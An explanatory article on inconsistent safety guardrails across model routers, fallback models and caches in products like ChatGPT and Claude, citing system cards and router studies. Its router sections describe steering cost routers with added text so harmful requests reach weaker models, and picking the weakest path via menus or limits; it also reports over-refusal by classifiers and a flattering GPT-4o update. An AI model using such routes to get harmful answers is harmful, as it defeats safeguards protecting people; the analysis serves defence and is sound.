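# Inconsistent guardrails across model routing, fallback models and cached responses

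## How one AI product comes to answer with several models

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude may use several language models behind a single interface, and the model that answers can change from one message to the next. The models differ in size, price, speed and guardrails. Guardrails are anything that shapes or blocks unsafe output, including a model's safety training, the instructions it receives, the filters around it and the rules attached to a user's account. One model may therefore refuse a request that another model in the same product answers, and the user may not notice that the model changed.

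ChatGPT uses several models, and the lineup has changed over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described GPT-5 as one system made of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router, which decides which model receives each request. Smaller "mini" versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI already planned to merge these into a single model, and it later did so in part. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that Plus and Pro subscribers got both quick and long answers from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while free users got another, GPT-5.6 Luna. The number of models grew again with GPT-6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-6 Sol for most paid chat, GPT-6 Astra for the most demanding setting and Luna for free users, along with older models that subscribers can still select manually. Voice conversations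 use a separate model, which since September 2026 has been able to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions, according to OpenAI's release notes.

### From the screen to the answer

A request's path through a product consists of the checks applied to it and the model or store that answers it. Products order these steps differently, and some lack one or two. At each step, it matters whether the guardrail is attached to the user, the model or the endpoint, which is the address where an app or program sends its requests. A guardrail attached to the user applies whichever model that person uses. One attached to the model applies wherever the company runs that model. One attached to an endpoint doesn't apply when the same person reaches the same model through a different endpoint.

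**Account and age settings.** Chat messages normally come from a user's account. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT estimates whether the account holder is under 18, even if they have given a date of birth, from signals such as what they talk about, when they use it and how long the account has existed. Accounts it places under 18 get less graphic violence, no adult-style roleplay and a few other restrictions. These restrictions apply to the account, but they work only if every model that might answer receives the age category and has been trained or instructed to act on it.

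**Input classifier.** Next, a safety classifier may read the request. This is a separate automated check that flags requests or outputs in a restricted area, such as help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 read memory, files, web search results and content from connected services as well as the latest message. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger the check.

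Companies attach these classifiers to different things. Anthropic ties them to the model, and Opus 5.5 has stricter biology classifiers than Opus 5 because it is more capable in that field. Microsoft rents out models from several developers through its Foundry service. By default, it filters the prompts and answers of all models except audio ones, but customers can change the filter for each deployment (a customer's own running copy of a model, with its own settings). They create a filter configuration and link it to one or more deployments, so two deployments of the same model can filter differently. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off.

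**Router.** The router is not much of a guardrail itself, but its choice of model determines which model-bound guardrails apply to a request. A filter bound to the endpoint can cover every model behind the router. Microsoft's router works this way, with one content filter for everything that passes to and from it. According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft's router accepts images but chooses a model from the text alone. A worrying picture sent with a harmless sentence therefore has no effect on which model it chooses.

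**System prompt.** The product usually places a set of standing instructions, the system prompt, before the conversation the model receives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules rank highest and apply to every model instance. "System" rules rank next, and OpenAI may vary them with the user's age or with the surface, meaning the app or service in which the model appears. The system prompt therefore depends mainly on the endpoint. A developer who calls a model directly supplies their own instructions and may not know what OpenAI has added above them. The system prompt is also a fairly weak guardrail. OpenAI noted in the GPT-5 card that system prompts are easy to change but affect output less than further training does.

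**Model.** Safety training is part of the model, so it applies in every app and endpoint that uses the model but doesn't carry over when another model takes over. Shared rules reduce the differences between models but don't remove them, and OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

An **output classifier** may run a second check on the answer while the model writes it or just after. For GPT-5, OpenAI built a two-tier biology monitor. A fast classifier flagged conversations that touched on biology, and a reasoning model then judged whether the answer was safe to show. OpenAI stated that this monitor covered all traffic of the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking and its mini version. The statement does not mention gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most questions. On Claude, a classifier can stop an answer halfway, and Anthropic's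 *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial answer.

**Cache.** Some products keep a response cache, a store of finished answers that they can return without running a model. The product may check the cache early in handling a request, but any answer it finds there went through whatever guardrails applied when a model first wrote it, possibly for a different user. The cache belongs to the endpoint and has no safety training of its own. A prompt cache, which appears in developer documentation and on bills, saves the model from processing a long text twice, but the model still writes a fresh answer.

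**Log.** The last guardrail works after the model has answered. OpenAI scans gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini conversations for attempts to create biological threats, bans the accounts responsible, and takes measures against people who return under another account. The log is kept at the endpoint, while the ban is attached to the user. To help trace a bad answer, the log must also record the served model, the one that produced the answer, which may differ from the one the user selected. Anthropic's developer interface returns the served model's name with each response.

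### The three switches

Three mechanisms change the path in mid-product: routing, fallback and caching. Companies have ordinary reasons for all of them.

Companies route requests mostly to save money and time, since a small model costs less to run and answers sooner. In ChatGPT's business version, OpenAI lets administrators redirect the router's reasoning requests to a mini model that doesn't use their credits. Charges for the router itself can reduce the savings. InfoQ points out that Microsoft bills for the text its router processes, on top of the price of the model that answers.

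Fallback means answering with a substitute model because the first one blocked the request, was unavailable or had reached a limit. ChatGPT uses it to manage capacity when a subscriber to the $200 plan uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, moving them automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. Anthropic uses fallback for safety as well. When a classifier on Opus 5 flags a higher-risk cybersecurity request, the Claude app can run the request again on the older Opus 4.8, on the reasoning that a less capable model can do less harm with it. In Anthropic's developer interface, only a classifier's decision triggers the built-in fallback, and an overload returns an error. The apps switch by default and label the answer with the model that wrote it, but developers have to set up the fallback first. The same flagged request to the same model can therefore get an answer in the app and a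 refusal in a program whose developer hasn't set up fallback.

Caching saves the cost and delay of running a model. Routing, fallback and caching can also combine. A router may send a request to one model, the system may fall back to a second, and the cache may serve the second model's answer to another user the next day.

### What counts as an inconsistency

An inconsistency is a difference in safety behaviour between paths that is unintended under the product's policy. Some differences are intended, so two differing answers are not enough to establish an inconsistency without checking the policy.

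Many differences in safeguards are deliberate. OpenAI places users it believes are under 18 in a separate experience with stricter protections on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The GPT-5 card announced a program that would loosen restrictions for vetted life scientists, giving them detailed answers to questions with both peaceful and harmful uses while still blocking help with weapons. Anthropic runs similar verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Companies also deliberately match a model's safeguards to its capability, so gaps in classifier coverage between a strong model and a weak one may be intended.

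It is harder to judge whether a difference between models is an inconsistency when the policy is unpublished or doesn't cover the case, because an outsider has to guess what was intended. Inconsistencies are easiest to identify when a rule applies on every path. OpenAI describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and the root rules among them also don't vary by app or age. If one model follows such a rule and another in the same product breaks it, that is an inconsistency however the policy is interpreted.

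Inconsistency also includes over-refusal, which means blocking or declining a harmless request. Anthropic warns developers that the fallback setting does not carry over to model calls made from inside a tool. If a classifier mistakenly flags an ordinary security question, the user may therefore get an answer in the main conversation but not in a subtask, even though nobody intended the difference.

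Comparisons between paths also have to account for chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. One refusal on path A and one answer on path B are therefore weak evidence of a difference, and a tester needs to compare rates over many requests, preferably with repeats. In the GPT-5 system card, gpt-5-main scored lower than its predecessor GPT-4o in several content categories. OpenAI attributed some of the drops to "natural noise" but found others, including the one for threatening hate speech, statistically significant.

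The same card allows a rough comparison between the two main models inside GPT-5. OpenAI tested them with known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer its safety rules forbid. On prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model, avoided unsafe output 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 93.4%. Their failure rates were therefore 0.5% and 6.6%, a thirteenfold gap. The reasoning model also did better in the other three categories. OpenAI compares each model with its predecessor rather than with the other model, so the card includes no significance test for this gap. The scores also cover only the models, whereas a complete path has account rules and often classifiers as well. Still, the reasoning model's lead in all four categories is hard to attribute to chance.

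### The average and the worst path

The failure rate of a path is the share of requests in a stated test set on which the path gives an answer its policy forbids. Suppose path r carries a share p_r of the traffic and has failure rate f_r. The failure rate of the whole product is then the weighted average

F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … , or for short F = Σ p_r f_r.

An average failure rate can hide a path that fails often. Suppose a product's main path takes 95% of requests and fails on 1% of them, while a backup path takes the other 5% and fails on 40%. The overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%. Out of 10,000 requests, the main path produces 95 failures and the backup path produces 200, or about two thirds of the total. A company that tests only its main model will report a failure rate of 1% instead of 2.95%.

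Repairing the backup path can reduce overall failures more than repairing the main path. Halving the main path's failure rate lowers the overall rate from 2.95% to about 2.5%, while cutting the backup path's rate from 40% to 10% lowers it to 1.45%.

In the formula, p_r should be the share of risky requests that take each path, because the failure rates come from a test set of risky requests. That share can differ a good deal from the path's share of all traffic. If the invented product sent 20% of risky requests to its backup path, perhaps because they tended to be long or to arrive after a usage limit, the overall failure rate would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%, with no change in either path's own failure rate.

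These averages don't apply to a person who can choose the path. That person faces 40%, the maximum of the f_r, even though 95% of traffic takes the safer path. Choosing may take no technical skill if the product has a model menu or a usage limit that the user can deliberately reach. Someone who can't choose can still try again. If the product assigned paths purely at random, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of reaching the backup path (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%). Real products seldom assign paths that way. For about an hour after a substitute model serves a conversation, for example, Anthropic's server-side fallback normally sends later requests in that conversation straight to the same substitute.

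## Routing by difficulty and cost

A cost router sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. This also sets the shares p_r in the formula above, including the share of risky requests each model receives, although the router's designers usually optimise only for quality and price. How much this matters depends on how many of the harmful requests go to the cheap model and how much worse it handles them.

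### From a score to a model

Much of the public research on cost routers uses RouteLLM, an open-source set of routers that choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, describe the method, a small model reads the request q and estimates its win rate, P(strong | q). This is the probability that the strong model would answer q better than the weak one. The operator picks a threshold t between 0 and 1, and the router follows one rule:

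strong model if P(strong | q) ≥ t, otherwise weak model.

With a threshold of t = 0.3, a request that scores 0.45 goes to the strong model and one that scores 0.2 goes to the weak model. Raising t sends more requests to the weak model and lowers the cost. The router chooses before either model writes anything. A cascade instead runs the cheap model first and calls the expensive one only if confidence in the first answer is too low.

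RouteLLM's routers estimate the strong model's win rate in different ways. The BERT router uses the small language model of that name to estimate the probabilities of a win by the strong model, a tie and a win by the weak one. The matrix factorisation router scores each model's quality on the request and converts the difference into a probability. A similarity router finds past requests that resemble the new one and works out which model people preferred on those. The causal-LLM router uses a version of Meta's Llama 3 to predict how well the weak model would do on a scale from 1 to 5, and a low prediction raises the strong model's estimated win rate.

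The training data consist mostly of preferences. RouteLLM's developers used 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people read answers from two models and vote for the better one, and added 120,000 synthetic comparisons that GPT-4 had judged. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, write the general aim of routing as choosing the router R that maximises

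λQ(R) − C(R),

where Q is the quality of the answers, C is their cost and λ sets how much quality is worth.

Votes record which answer people liked, correctness labels record whether an answer was right, and prices record what it cost to produce. None of these signals accounts for harm, so a short, simply worded harmful request can count as easy on all of them if the weak model can answer it fluently. Some routers check for sensitive topics or work under a safety limit, but a plain cost router does neither.

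Training on votes may even lead a router to send harmful requests to the weak model. If the strong model refuses a harmful request and the weak model answers it, a voter who wanted the answer will probably prefer the weak model, and a router trained on that vote will tend to send similar requests there. This mechanism is a guess, but it would fit Kassem and colleagues' counts of where harmful prompts went.

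### The GPT-5 router of August 2025

GPT-5 brought automatic routing to ChatGPT's general audience. According to OpenAI, the router chose between gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as to think hard. OpenAI kept training it on signals from real use: manual model switches, how often people preferred a response, and measured correctness. Those signals did not include harm. The type of conversation could in principle separate a question about weapons from one about cooking, but OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for choosing one model over the other.

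The thirteenfold gap between the two models on jailbreaks about non-violent crime was one of four results. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into prompts from its refusal tests and used automated graders to check whether each output was unsafe. The score is the share of outputs that passed.

| Prompts about | gpt-5-thinking: score (failure rate) | gpt-5-main: score (failure rate) | Ratio of failure rates |
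|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.995 (0.5%) | 0.934 (6.6%) | 13 |
| Violence | 0.999 (0.1%) | 0.948 (5.2%) | 52 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.999 (0.1%) | 0.978 (2.2%) | 22 |
| Sexual content | 0.995 (0.5%) | 0.967 (3.3%) | 7 |

The largest ratios are imprecise because a score rounded to 0.999 could mean a failure rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%. The ratio for violence could therefore be from about 34 to 105. The difference of roughly five percentage points is more reliable.

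This gap predates the router. GPT-4o and o3, the predecessors of gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, failed 6.3% and 1.5% of the time on non-violent crime. The reasoning line has since improved, while the fast line has stayed about the same. With GPT-5, software began choosing between the fast and reasoning models by default, a choice users had previously made in a menu.

If jailbreak attempts about non-violent crime were routed in the same proportions as other questions, most of which went to gpt-5-main, the combined failure rate was between about 3.6% and 6.6%. The rate would be lower if jailbreaks tended to look complex, which is plausible because many are long. The jailbreaks in this test differ from the simple harmful requests that a cost router is most likely to misjudge.

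External testing focused on gpt-5-thinking, although the fast model had a higher failure rate and handled most of the traffic. More than 400 external testers spent over 5,000 hours on campaigns that OpenAI describes as assessing risks from gpt-5-thinking. In one campaign, 25 specialists in defence, intelligence and security compared it with o3 on planning violent attacks and judged it safer 65% of the time. Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, ran nearly a million adversarial conversations against gpt-5-thinking. There are good reasons to test the more capable model hardest, and some campaigns took place inside ChatGPT, where the router was presumably running and may have sent some prompts to the fast model.

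The gap extended beyond jailbreaks. On the hard version of HealthBench, a test of medical answers, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2% and gpt-5-main 25.5%. A router could classify a worrying symptom described in a few plain words as an easy question and send it to the weaker model. OpenAI also noted that gpt-5-main had got worse at a test of whether a model puts system instructions above user instructions. This matters for any product that relies on its system prompt to make several models follow its rules.

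### How ChatGPT chooses now

OpenAI has changed the arrangement repeatedly since then. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reported that the company had removed the router for free users and subscribers to the $5 plan, who got GPT-5.2 Instant by default, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Removing a router eliminates one source of inconsistency, but it doesn't necessarily make the product safer, because if the fast model fails more often, sending it every request raises the average failure rate.

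When GPT-5.4 was the latest model, users could still turn on automatic switching, the old Auto function, under a "Configure" menu, according to The Decoder. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* again described the default for all logged-in users as a single auto-switching system.

By November 2026, users mostly set the amount of thinking themselves. OpenAI lists four levels, called Instant, Medium, High and Extra High, and GPT-6 Sol runs all of them when a subscriber selects GPT-6. In a newer version of the menu, GPT-6.2 replaces it. ChatGPT Business still offers some automatic choice through a setting called "Higher intelligence", which controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking on its own when the user has selected Instant. GPT-5.6 Luna serves free users and those on the cheap Go plan, including for their harder questions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT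 Users* reported in October that these users would get GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's later page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

When one model runs every reasoning setting, the settings share its safety training. They may still behave differently, because longer reasoning gives a model more chance to apply its rules to the request, an effect OpenAI claimed for its reasoning models when it launched GPT-5. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tests safety at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, such as Instant, because the vast majority of usage happens there, and tests capabilities at the highest. Testing safety where most usage happens is sensible, but a score at one setting can't show how the others compare.

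OpenAI's later system cards still report by model. In December 2025, OpenAI gave separate results for the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5.2, and both were nearly perfect on two tests with malicious instructions hidden in emails or tool results. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, the mid-priced Terra and the cheap Luna. OpenAI treats all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and adapts the safeguards to each model. For GPT-6, OpenAI added an appendix on Sol and Luna to the Astra card on 22 September 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists further updates on both models from October.

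OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and on internal and external attempts to break it. The Free Press Journal relays a similar claim for GPT-6 in ChatGPT, particularly for attacks spread over several messages. These claims compare a new model with an old one and don't give the gap between two models that might receive the same request today. It would be a mistake to estimate that gap from the 2025 figures.

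### Where cost routers send harmful prompts

The GPT-5 scores measure how each model handles the harmful prompts it receives, but not where a router sends prompts. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin measured routing with their DSC ("diverse, simple and categorized") benchmark, published in March 2026 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. The benchmark sorts requests by type and counts how many of each type a router sends to the strong model.

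The benchmark includes many deliberately easy tasks, such as single-operation arithmetic and beginners' programming exercises, as well as 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a common safety test set. Kassem and colleagues ran three of RouteLLM's routers and two commercial ones from Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models. One Bedrock router chose between a small and a large Llama 3 model, and the other between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

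| Router | Harmful prompts sent to the weaker model | Simple coding tasks sent to the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 96% | 0% |
| BERT | 92% | 0% |
| Causal LLM | 52% | 8% |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 31% | 68% |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 90% | 70% |

The matrix factorisation router sent every one-step sum to GPT-4o, but only two of the 50 harmful prompts. It seems to have routed by topic and hardly at all by difficulty. When Kassem and colleagues added words associated with maths or code to requests on other subjects, the route changed in 98% of cases on average. They had chosen easy tasks that the weak model could handle as well as the strong one, so the money spent on GPT-4o for these tasks was wasted.

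The safety test used Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the weak model and GPT-4o as the strong one. The researchers tried the harmful prompts as plain text, with an automated attack of moderate strength, and with persuasion techniques. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers every time in all three settings. GPT-4o gave none to the plain prompts or the automated attack, but the persuasion techniques succeeded 60% of the time. For plain harmful prompts, putting the matrix factorisation router in front of the two models therefore raises the failure rate from GPT-4o's 0% to 96%.

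Zhang and colleagues' data also support the finding. They computed the median win rate each router gave to several sets of prompts. The matrix factorisation router's median was 0.24 for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 0.26 for grade-school maths and 0.10 for harmful prompts, many of them with jailbreaks added. The BERT router also gave harmful prompts its lowest median, 0.42, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 for the other sets. An operator who set either router's threshold at the median for ordinary knowledge questions would send more than half of the harmful prompts to the weak model. This evidence is not fully independent of the earlier finding, since both groups appear to have used the same 50 AdvBench questions.

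The age of the models in the DSC benchmark limits its results considerably. Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. The step from 0% to 96% depends on the extreme contrast between an early open model with very little safety training and a commercial one. The two main GPT-5 models, by contrast, came from one company, shared a safety-training method and differed by only a few percentage points. The routing shares come from the router and its training data, so they may carry over better, but only to routers trained in a similar way.

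Sending a high share of harmful prompts to the weaker model is not always a problem either. If both models would refuse a request, a well-designed cost router should choose the cheaper one. This may be what happened with the Bedrock router for Claude models, which sent 90% of harmful prompts to Haiku. Kassem and colleagues measured harmful answers only for the GPT-4o and Mistral-7B pair, so their Claude result doesn't show whether Haiku answered those prompts.

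The sample is also small. Zero failures on 50 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 4.5%, at 90% confidence. A language model did the grading. For the Bedrock router with Llama models, the paper gives the share sent to the larger model as 69.3%. A single run of 50 prompts can't produce that percentage, so it is unclear what the figure counts.

The cause of the pattern is also unresolved. Kassem and colleagues searched the training data for the closest matches to 48 harmful prompts that had gone to the weak model, and found highly similar examples for 45 of them. They suggest that the preference data may act as a backdoor, a hidden weakness introduced through training. But they also write that the training data for harmful prompts mostly favour the strong model, which counts against this explanation.

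### Steering a router, and detecting it

People can also steer a router deliberately by adding text that changes a request's score. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three risks: an attacker can raise costs by pushing simple requests to the expensive model, lower quality by pushing hard requests to the cheap one, or bypass safety by pushing harmful requests to the model with weaker guardrails. In the first two cases, the attacker is typically a go-between who alters other people's requests on the way, whereas a user can bypass safety by altering their own.

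In tests of four RouteLLM routers, GPT-4o was the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, was the weak one. Raising costs was the easiest attack. In most tests, attackers who could see the router's scores redirected more than 85% of the requests bound for Mixtral to GPT-4o. Attempts to lower quality usually succeeded less than 60% of the time.

To test safety, Zhang and colleagues used 250 harmful prompts, made from 50 questions, each in plain form and with four kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them and Mixtral to 76%. The researchers set each router's threshold to send half of the prompts to each model, which would give an expected failure rate of about 43%. The measured rate was between 40.4% and 45.2%, depending on the router. Even without any attempt to steer the routing, the routed system failed about four times as often as GPT-4o alone.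 Because the researchers chose the even split, we can't infer from this result how often a live router would pick Mixtral.

Steering the matrix factorisation router raised the failure rate from 42.8% to 73.4%, close to the 76% for Mixtral alone. An attacker who controls the route gets a failure rate close to that of the worst path, as expected from the average-versus-maximum argument. The other routers were harder to steer: the most effective attack on each raised the rate to 52.4% for the BERT router, 58.9% for the similarity router and 50.8% for the causal-LLM router. Some attacks on the causal-LLM router had no effect.

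As a defence, Zhang and colleagues propose RerouteGuard, a filter that reads each request before the router does. They trained it to tell matching pairs of requests (both normal or both manipulated) from mismatched pairs (one of each). The filter pairs each new request with four normal requests from its training data and blocks the new request if at least three of the four pairs look mismatched. The check takes about 0.009 seconds, compared with 0.04 to 8 seconds for the routers.

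The pairs were important because a version that judged each request on its own flagged more than 85% of normal prompts in the knowledge and maths tests. Taking a majority vote among the four routers did not help. Text that fooled one usually fooled the others, so attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

On four test sets, RerouteGuard detected nearly all of the manipulated requests. The average false-alarm rate is given as below 2.5% in the paper's introduction and below 4% in its conclusion. In a separate test, the filter wrongly flagged about 4% of 11,421 complex but honest requests. At rates between 2.5% and 4%, a product would block 250 to 400 of every 10,000 harmless requests. That is a lot of over-refusal for a check that most users would never need, and an operator might prefer to send flagged requests to the stronger model instead.

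Zhang and colleagues also let attackers adapt to the filter. Attackers who could see only the scores from the router and the filter failed completely, but those with full access to the internals succeeded in 26% to 32% of cases. A company that keeps its router and filter private is therefore better protected than one that runs published versions of both.

It is unclear how well the filter would protect against the safety risk, because the detection tests used harmless questions with manipulative text added, and the researchers did not run the filter on their 250 harmful prompts. The filter also checks only for manipulation, so a harmful request in plain words passes through to the router, which may still choose the weaker model.

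### A guarantee about the cheap model

*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026), presented at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, describes a router with a statistical limit on how often the cheap model fails. The paper uses "safety" in a narrow sense. Sending a request to the cheap model counts as unsafe only if that model gets the answer wrong and the expensive one would have got it right. If both would be wrong, the choice counts as safe because routing hasn't made the result worse.

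In the method's first stage, a simple statistical model, the gate, uses a numerical summary of the request to estimate the probability that the cheap model is safe to use. A high score sends the request to the cheap model, the reverse of RouteLLM's rule. In the second stage, the researchers use requests with known outcomes that were not in the gate's training data to look for the lowest threshold at which they can be confident that the share of violations is acceptable.

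That confidence comes from the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard upper limit on a true rate given a count. If 20 of 100 requests above a threshold were violations, the observed rate is 20%, but the 90% upper bound is about 26%. A threshold with that record would pass for a tolerance of 30% and fail for one of 25%. Write V(t) for the violation rate among requests sent to the cheap model at threshold t, α for the tolerance and δ for the accepted chance of error. The guarantee for the chosen threshold t* is then

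Pr(V(t*) > α) ≤ δ.

Uddin and Bauer set δ at 10% and routed between Mixtral and GPT-4, using a dataset in which an average request cost $0.0013 on Mixtral and $0.0319 on GPT-4. On grade-school maths, with a tolerance of 30%, their gate sent 37% of requests to Mixtral, had a violation rate of 28% and saved 35% of the cost. Ordinary tuning sent 60% to Mixtral, but its violation rate of 31.7% exceeded the tolerance. On MMLU, with a tolerance of 20%, the gate sent 90% to Mixtral, had a violation rate of 19.1% and saved 87% of the cost. These figures come from a single split of the data, but they show how meeting the guarantee limits savings when the gate has trouble telling easy questions from hard ones.

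None of this limits harm, because the labels only record right and wrong answers to maths and knowledge questions, and a detailed, accurate answer to a dangerous request would count as correct. The limit also applies to all routed requests together. If one in a thousand were harmful and the cheap model mishandled every one, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, well within a tolerance of 20%. Uddin and Bauer acknowledge that some groups of requests may exceed the limit, and that it depends on live requests resembling the calibration data. People who search for requests that fail would break that condition.

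The mathematics would work with other labels. A company could mark a request as a violation when the cheap model gives a forbidden answer and the expensive one doesn't, and calibrate on harmful prompts. Whether any threshold could then succeed depends on a ratio that Uddin and Bauer use to judge feasibility,

C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα),

where π is the share of requests that are safe to send to the cheap model. The gate must let safe requests through at least C times as often as unsafe ones. For Mixtral on grade-school maths C was 1.28, and the authors regard values above 2 as typically out of reach for a gate like theirs. On Zhang and colleagues' 250 prompts, Mixtral gave harmful answers to 76% and GPT-4o to 10.4%, so at least 65.6% of the prompts were unsafe to send to Mixtral. With a tolerance of 1%, C comes to about 190.

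## Switching models because a request looks risky

Unlike plain cost routers, which don't assess harm, some systems switch models when a safety classifier flags a request. OpenAI has sent emotional conversations to a model designed to handle them more carefully than the default. OpenAI and Anthropic have also sent requests about hacking to a less capable model than the one the user selected, and Anthropic has done the same with requests about biology. A more careful substitute helps only if its guardrails are better than the default model's. A less capable substitute may have looser guardrails, because the company relies on its limited ability to do harm.

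### Sensitive messages and a more careful model

OpenAI began testing safety routing in ChatGPT in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained it in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. It decided separately for each message, and the switch was temporary.

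Earlier that month, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had presented switching models as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Turley's statement extended it to anything sensitive or emotional. Users who inspected the system found that some requests went to a model named gpt-5-chat-safety. They also found a second model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which seemed to receive requests for something potentially illegal.

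If the detector misses a sensitive message, the default model answers it as if the router didn't exist. Let d be the share of sensitive messages that the detector catches. The failure rate for sensitive messages is then

F = d × f(careful) + (1 − d) × f(default).

Suppose the detector catches 80% of sensitive messages and sends them to the careful model, which answers 2% of them badly. The default model gets the rest and answers 10% of them badly. The overall rate of bad answers is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. More than half of the bad answers come from the 20% of messages that the detector missed, and even a careful model that made no mistakes would only lower the rate to 2%.

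Choosing a model message by message creates another gap, because the conversation returns to the default model. Someone may describe a crisis, get a careful answer, and then ask a short practical question that looks ordinary by itself. If the detector checks only that question, the default model answers it. The default model would normally still receive the earlier messages, including the careful answer, which may influence its reply. Turley's statement doesn't specify how much of the conversation the detector checked, so we can't tell how often this happened.

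Many of the complaints were that ChatGPT revealed which model was active only when the user asked. One user, known as Lex, tested the router and found that it often redirected harmless emotional or personal prompts, as well as questions about the model's own persona or awareness. Others reported similar results. Critics called the system patronising and objected that it didn't clearly separate protecting children from restricting everyone. The tests were informal and don't give a rate of false alarms, but they suggest that the detector reacted to emotional language in general, not only to signs of danger.

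OpenAI also had a reason not to leave the choice entirely to users. In spring 2025, an update had made GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked for its warmth, so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. OpenAI withdrew the update. People strongly attached to GPT-4o were among the most likely to object to a switch, and some of them may also have been among those OpenAI was most worried about.

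OpenAI soon improved the default model as well. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), an update on 3 October cut the number of responses that fell short of the company's standards for conversations about distress by 65% to 80%. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the work. In the invented example, a 70% cut would lower the default model's failure rate from 10% to 3%. The default model alone would then do better than the whole routed system had before, and the two together would fail 2.2% of the time. A better default model also covers messages that the detector misses and follow-up questions that return to the default model. It is unclear whether the safety router still runs.

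### Flagged requests and a weaker model

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure. It also warned that the monitors could mistake legitimate security work, and occasionally work unrelated to security, for an attack.

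At first, OpenAI mostly ran these checks on accounts. Affected users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the Trusted Access for Cyber program, in which individuals verify their identity and companies can apply for a whole team. OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. Switching the whole account avoids the follow-up problem of message-by-message routing, because an innocent-looking second question also goes to the weaker model. But a developer wrongly flagged once would presumably lose the stronger model for ordinary coding too.

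Anthropic switches models at the level of the conversation. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights, the numbers that training produces. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of competing AI models, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities, for instance by training another model on its output). When one of these classifiers fires, an Opus model can answer instead.

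### What happens after a classifier fires

For cybersecurity, the decision has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which combines its own assessment with the probe's result to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained this second model on harmful exchanges and on attacks from its automated testers. The training gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out with tools, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

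The block comes with one of five refusal categories that Anthropic defines for developers: cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. Some refusals have no category. The category determines which substitute, if any, Anthropic recommends. The table combines Anthropic's developer documentation with two of its help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

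| Flagged request | Sent to Fable 5 or 5.1 | Sent to Opus 5.5 | Sent to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with peaceful and harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model answers (no fallback at launch) | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
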